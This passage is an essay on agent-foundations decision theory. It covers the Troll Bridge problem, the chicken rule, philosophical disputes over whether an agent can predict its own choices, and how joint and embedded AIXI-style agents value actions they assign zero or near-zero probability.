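1. Suppose I can prove that crossing pays −10, and suppose that I cross.
2. I can also prove that staying pays 0. So I didn't cross because crossing looked better.
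3. Then I was exploring, or I had given crossing probability zero and crossed anyway, which could happen only if my logic were inconsistent.
4. In either case, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.

By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing yields −10, so it stops crossing except to explore. The chicken rule was meant to block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, but here it is a step in a new spurious proof.

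In a version without exploration, where the troll acts only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, the agent would refuse to cross even if the penalty for the explosion were only 0.000001. It refuses because it is certain that crossing would lead to the worst outcome. An agent that weighed risks would judge that its logic is probably consistent and that a payoff of 10 is well worth the gamble.

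One commenter found the reasoning sane, since an agent that requires proof before acting would cross only if its logic had failed. The post's author replied that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to before judging whether it would be insane. A player who starts from "I would have to be mad to play that" may avoid a good move that looks mad only because the player avoids it.

Experience doesn't protect the agent either. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the longer proof, that a logical inductor with exploration may cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the argument and stop, despite having plenty of data on crossing. After that, it crosses only when exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge every time and the new data are consistent with the proof.

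An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't reason about proofs, so the troll can only punish its exploration. If the learner starts with a low estimate for crossing, every trial goes badly and it may never learn to cross. If it starts with a high estimate, it crosses because crossing looks best, gets 10, and keeps crossing. The outcome depends on its starting estimate, as it did for the bandit agent. The troll could instead punish every crossing that isn't justified by a record of successful ones. No learner could build up such a record, so every crossing would be punished and staying put would not be a mistake.

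*Musings on Exploration* doesn't count Troll Bridge as a good argument against agents that explore and then use conditional expectations. It describes the troll as blowing up the bridge exactly when the agent's exploration step is active, and argues that some analogue of this problem plausibly applies to almost any agent. This is fair with regard to the punished exploration, which also hurts the ordinary learner. But an optimistic learner gets across, while the logical agent refuses to cross whatever probability it starts with, even though it would have been safe if it had crossed because crossing looked best.

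## Whether a learning agent can come to know its own choice

The ordinary learner at the troll's bridge predicts rewards but not its own actions. Other learners predict both. If such a learner always takes the $5, experience alone should push its probability of taking the $10 towards zero. The ratio formula then divides by a number approaching zero, even without a proof that the learner won't take the $10. Whether the analyst's zero and the program's zero can both occur in one agent therefore depends on whether an agent can predict its choice while still making it.

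### Betting on one's own choice

Philosophers disagree about whether a person can assign a probability to an action while still deciding whether to take it. According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that nobody can, while James Joyce and Alan Hájek hold that people can.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on bets. On a common view, your degree of belief in a claim is the highest price you would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. Suppose you are choosing between the two bills, you prefer the $10, and someone offers you a bet that returns $1 if you take the $10. You can buy the bet and then take the $10, so you would pay up to $1 for it. If betting prices measure belief, you are already certain that you will take the $10. But Levi also holds that an action is an option only if you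 regard it as a serious possibility that you will take it. You are certain that you won't take the $5, so the $10 is your only option. The same would happen in every decision, so a theory of rational choice would never have any options to rule out.

Levi says that probabilities for one's own options would leave the theory of choice without a use, though he doesn't say they are contradictory. He also agrees with Spohn that they are useless in deliberation. To compare the bills, you need to know what each would bring, not how likely you are to take it.

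Wlodek Rabinowicz objected that being willing to buy the bet and take the $10 together doesn't show that you would buy the bet on its own. If you had any doubt about taking the $10, you would be foolish to pay a full dollar for a bet that returns at most a dollar. Levi replied that buying the bet and taking the $10 is itself one of your options, so you can't doubt that you will carry it out. If you consider the bet on its own, you are no longer deliberating about the bills.

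This reply saves the argument but makes the price a poor measure of belief. Unlike a bet on a coin toss, which doesn't affect the coin, a bet on your own action gives you a reason to take that action. If someone offered you a free bet that paid $6 if you took the $5, you would take the $5 and end up with $11. Your willingness to do so doesn't show what you expected to do before the offer.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek rejects this argument and several others. He adds that if Levi's view were true, then whenever anyone deliberated, there would be claims to which nobody could rationally assign a probability, and both the ratio formula and the usual rule for learning from evidence would face problems.

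Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, defends self-prediction differently, arguing that your beliefs about what you are about to do are closely tied to the immediate causes of your doing it. Even if you know that people like you take the $5 nineteen times in twenty, deciding to take the $10 gives you better evidence than that statistic, so you are free to believe what you like about your own action. This is plausible for people, but it assumes that the belief follows the decision. The five-and-ten program reverses that order by finding a proof and then acting on it.

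Self-prediction also matters to a dispute about deterministic laws of nature, under which some combinations of laws, past events and human actions are impossible. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* discusses an argument by Adam Elga that uses two decisions. In both, you are confident in a set of deterministic laws, D. In the first, you raise your hand to bet that D is true, or keep it down to bet that D is false. In the second, you get a large prize if the past was such that, under D, you will raise your hand. You also get a small extra prize for keeping your hand down. Elga expects you to raise your hand in the first decision. A causal decision theorist keeps it down in the second, because nobody can change the past.

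The combination of D, H and a lowered hand has probability zero, and so has the combination of D, not-H and a raised hand. Elga assumes that these zeros remain when you suppose that you take either action. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Supposing that you raise your hand, H is at least as probable as D.
2. Supposing that you keep it down, H is at most as probable as not-D.
3. The causal theorist keeps the hand down however small the extra prize is, so H can't be more probable on raising it than on keeping it down.
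4. So D is no more probable on raising your hand than not-D is on keeping it down.
5. Raising your hand is then not the better bet in the first decision.

Fusco replies that the two decisions offer different prizes, and that prizes can rationally change how likely you think you are to take each action. You therefore needn't assign your actions the same probabilities in both decisions, so the steps can't be combined. The same effect appears in the case of the traveller fleeing Death, where leaning towards Aleppo makes it more likely that Death is waiting there. This defence of causal decision theory requires an agent that keeps predicting its own choice while it deliberates, which Levi rules out.

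### Acting against the prediction

A designer can also prevent an agent from proving that it won't take a given action. The chicken rule does this by making a program take any action it can prove it won't take. If Peano arithmetic proved that the program won't take the $10, the program would take it, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists.

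The program still takes only one of the bills, and someone reasoning in a stronger system may be able to prove which. The rule only keeps the program's own system from proving that it won't take the other one. In the comments on the post co-written with abramdemski, Garrabrant says that a program with this rule will, given enough time, prove that each bill pays its face value.

A reader called Shmi was baffled by the rule and asked how the program could take the $5 if an accurate analysis shows that it takes the $10. Vladimir Nesov answered that the program needs a response ready for every result the analysis might give, although only one result can occur. That response need not agree with the result. If the program is written to do the opposite of the result, the analysis can never return an accurate answer, and the situation in which it returned one was never real. The program can't determine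 this in advance, so it must be able to reason inside situations that may turn out to be impossible.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* makes a similar claim about free agents in general. We can't always predict what an agent will do, even if we have full information about her and her situation and she uses no random device. An obvious example is someone who hears each prediction and then defies it.

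Some environments prevent certainty without any such rule. Suppose someone offers an agent two buttons and pays it $100, minus $1 for every percentage point of probability it had given to the button it presses. If it was certain of pressing the left one, the left pays nothing and the right pays $100, so it presses the right. Demski, writing as abramdemski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, uses an offer of this kind to argue that designers can't require an agent to know its own action in every situation. (CDT and EDT are causal and evidential decision theory.)

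The chicken rule doesn't determine what the untaken bill is worth. A program with this rule can still suppose that it takes that bill, but the only scenarios in which it does so may be ones where arithmetic is inconsistent. It then values the bill by what would happen in those scenarios. This is harmless if the payoff depends only on the bill, but it was disastrous at the troll's bridge, where the troll reacted to the inconsistency.

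### Letting the probability shrink

Christiano (2018) defends evidential decision theory in *EDT vs CDT 2*, but acknowledges one important argument for causal decision theory, that the evidential theory can involve conditioning on the impossible. Jessica Taylor proposed a way around this, which replaces the agent that never takes the $10 with a series of agents that take it with smaller and smaller positive probabilities ε. The ratio formula values taking the bill at $10 for every agent in the series, so we can use the same value for the agent at the limit, which never takes it. This agent needs no exploration and no data from exploring.

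However, many series end at the same agent, and their limits can differ. Suppose a share s of the rare $10 choices happen because a cosmic ray has damaged the program, and repairs cost $8. The ratio is now 10 − 8s for every ε. If all the rare choices come from damage, the limit is $2 and the agent prefers the $5. If none do, the limit is $10. In both cases the final agent runs the same code and takes the $5 with certainty, so the limit can't be calculated until someone specifies how the agent would come to take the $10.

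Demski uses these limits to argue that causal and evidential decision theory should agree. Suppose an agent chooses a probability for each action, and nothing else in the world influences the random draw that selects one. If the agent knows the probabilities it has chosen, it learns nothing more about the past or other agents from the result of the draw. Whatever still varies with the action must be an effect of it, so the evidential and causal values are the same. The argument requires every action to have a positive probability, and Taylor's limits extend it to actions with zero probability.

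abramdemski adds an argument from learning: an agent shouldn't have beliefs about its options that it could systematically correct. Imagine matching pennies against an opponent who sees your move before playing. You win nothing every time. A causal reasoner thinks after each round that the other move would have won $1, and since it can't tell beforehand which move it will make, it values both at 50 cents. If it can sit out for a sure 25 cents, it keeps playing and keeps getting nothing. An evidential reasoner values both moves at zero and takes the 25 cents.

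The argument works because the agent keeps playing. Neither it nor Demski's Dutch book applies to actions that an agent never takes, as stated in the post's section "The Major Caveat". One could require beliefs about such actions to equal Taylor's limits, but the post contains no argument for this requirement.

Karl Popper's approach avoids limits by treating conditional probability as basic, as Hájek also recommends. The ordinary multiplication rule still holds:

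P(get $10 and take it) = P(get $10 | take it) × P(take it)

If the agent is certain not to take the $10, this becomes 0 = x × 0, which is true for every x. Popper's axioms therefore allow the agent to expect either $10 or nothing from taking the bill. In 1994, the philosopher Vann McGee showed that Popper's conditional probabilities can be translated into infinitesimal ones and back, so Popper's approach is more closely related to the one using limits than it appears.

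They also share a weakness when the action is logically impossible. In Popper's system, everything has probability 1 given a contradiction. So a program that knows its code outputs "5" would assign probability 1, given that it takes the $10, both to getting $10 and to getting nothing. This parallels the vacuist view that all counterpossibles are true, with probability 1 in place of truth.

### When the agent's actions are part of the data

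AIXI treats its actions as inputs and predicts only what follows them. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant called joint AIXI, which uses a mixture of all computable hypotheses to predict actions and observations as a single sequence. The mixture gives every finite sequence a probability above zero, so joint AIXI can condition on any next action after any history without dividing by zero.

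Joint AIXI's own action now counts as evidence, since hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight over those that didn't. This could help the agent notice a copy of itself, but it also interferes with learning. Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its mixture, so it can't represent its own behaviour exactly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and ask what the agent can still learn.

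The negative result uses a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and then sees the same digit. For some sequences of actions, the mixture never converges to this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole run of correct observations falls to zero. The positive result depends on rescaling the mixture's probabilities at each step, because they can add up to less than 1 when some programs stop producing output. With this small change, the agent learns any deterministic environment, in the sense that its probability for the next observation approaches 1 whatever actions it takes.

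Both results concern observations that follow actions the agent takes, and neither guarantees good estimates for the actions it doesn't take. Wyeth and Hutter also leave open whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequences itself, and whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* starts from a similar agent but assumes that its hypotheses do include the truth about its own behaviour. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes the agent and its environment together. The agent predicts what would follow each action by conditioning on that action. Conditioning is undefined if the agent gives the action probability zero, so the paper assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning a positive probability for every possible history. Including one universe where everything happens at random is enough to guarantee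 this.

If the agent also gives the true universe some weight from the start, its predictions converge to the truth, including those about its own actions. A learner with a deterministic policy therefore gets arbitrarily close to certainty about its choice, but does not reach it at any finite time. This answers the question that Levi and Hájek dispute, at least for these idealised agents, which can predict their own actions and still choose.

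The assumption isn't easy to satisfy, because the agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs, and those beliefs have to include that behaviour. Adding the missing policy to the beliefs may change the policy. One solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how programs will probably behave, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program asks whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then does the opposite of what the oracle answers, the oracle answers at random, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach because the agent's actions no longer have to be treated as an adversary's, though it still requires unlimited computing power.

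### What near-certainty does to the other bill

An invented example shows what can happen to the $10 option as such an agent learns to predict itself. The agent is myopic and begins with three hypotheses, under all of which the $5 bill pays $5.

| What the agent does | What the $10 bill pays | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the $5 | $10 | 96% |
| Picks at random | $10 | 1% |
| Picks at random | $0 | 3% |

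Conditioning on taking the $10 eliminates the first hypothesis, although it contains a good rule for what the bill pays. The other two remain in the ratio of 1 to 3, so the agent values the bill at $2.50 and takes the $5. After twenty such rounds, it gives taking the $10 a probability of about one in 50 million, but it still values the bill at $2.50 because both random hypotheses predicted those rounds equally well.

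In a modified version of the example, the first hypothesis is that the agent takes the $10 by mistake once in a million rounds. The agent starts by taking the $5 as before, but each round halves the weight of the random hypotheses and leaves the weight of the first almost unchanged. After fourteen rounds, the first hypothesis has a probability of about 44 percent even conditional on the agent taking the $10. The agent now expects the $10 bill to be worth about $5.80, so it takes the bill and finds that it is good.

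The two agents have nearly the same beliefs about what they will do and the same evidence about money. One keeps taking the $5 and the other stops, because of a one-in-a-million detail about how the agent might slip. This is the same problem as with Taylor's limits, but it arises here even though the learner's probabilities never reach zero.

An agent can avoid it by keeping its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting agent, does this, so its own action changes only its beliefs about which policy it is running. With the same starting figures, it would assign a 97 percent probability to the $10 bill being good, value the bill at $9.70, and take it. But the separation also restores the agent-environment boundary, which has disadvantages when the agent meets a copy of itself.

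*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows what an agent can gain without that boundary. Two identical agents repeatedly play the game in which mutual cooperation brings 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and a lone defector 3. They care only about the current round. Each gives a probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats it as an independent draw from the same collection of policies. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this collection would have defected in every round so far against an opponent that did the same. Each agent cooperates once

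α > m / (1 + m)

For example, suppose α is 0.2 and m starts at 1, then falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after one, two and three rounds of defection. The threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 over those rounds, so both agents defect three times and cooperate from then on. Their matching moves have convinced them that they are probably copies, so each treats its own cooperation as good evidence that the other will cooperate. If α is too small, they defect forever.

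Once the agents are certain of cooperating, the value of defecting has to be defined as a limit, as their beliefs approach certainty of mutual cooperation. If the remaining probability ε is all on mutual defection, a defector expects 1, and cooperating is better. If ε is all on one agent defecting while the other cooperates, the defector expects 3 and should defect. The paper calls the chosen limit a "conditional completion" and lets each agent have its own. It also defines a version that all agents share, using a separate probability distribution, supplied by nature or a designer, that specifies how the agents' policies are related. An agent uses that distribution only for actions that have probability zero in the real universe.

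The paper also proves that, without it, agents that have to learn about rewards as well as about each other can keep following bad policies. For any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs, with suitable completions, under which every agent correctly predicts everything that happens and none sees a reason to change. "Always take the $5" is such a policy if the agent's completion assigns a payoff of zero to taking the $10. The agent can then know exactly what it will do and be right about every payoff it receives, but wrong about the $10.
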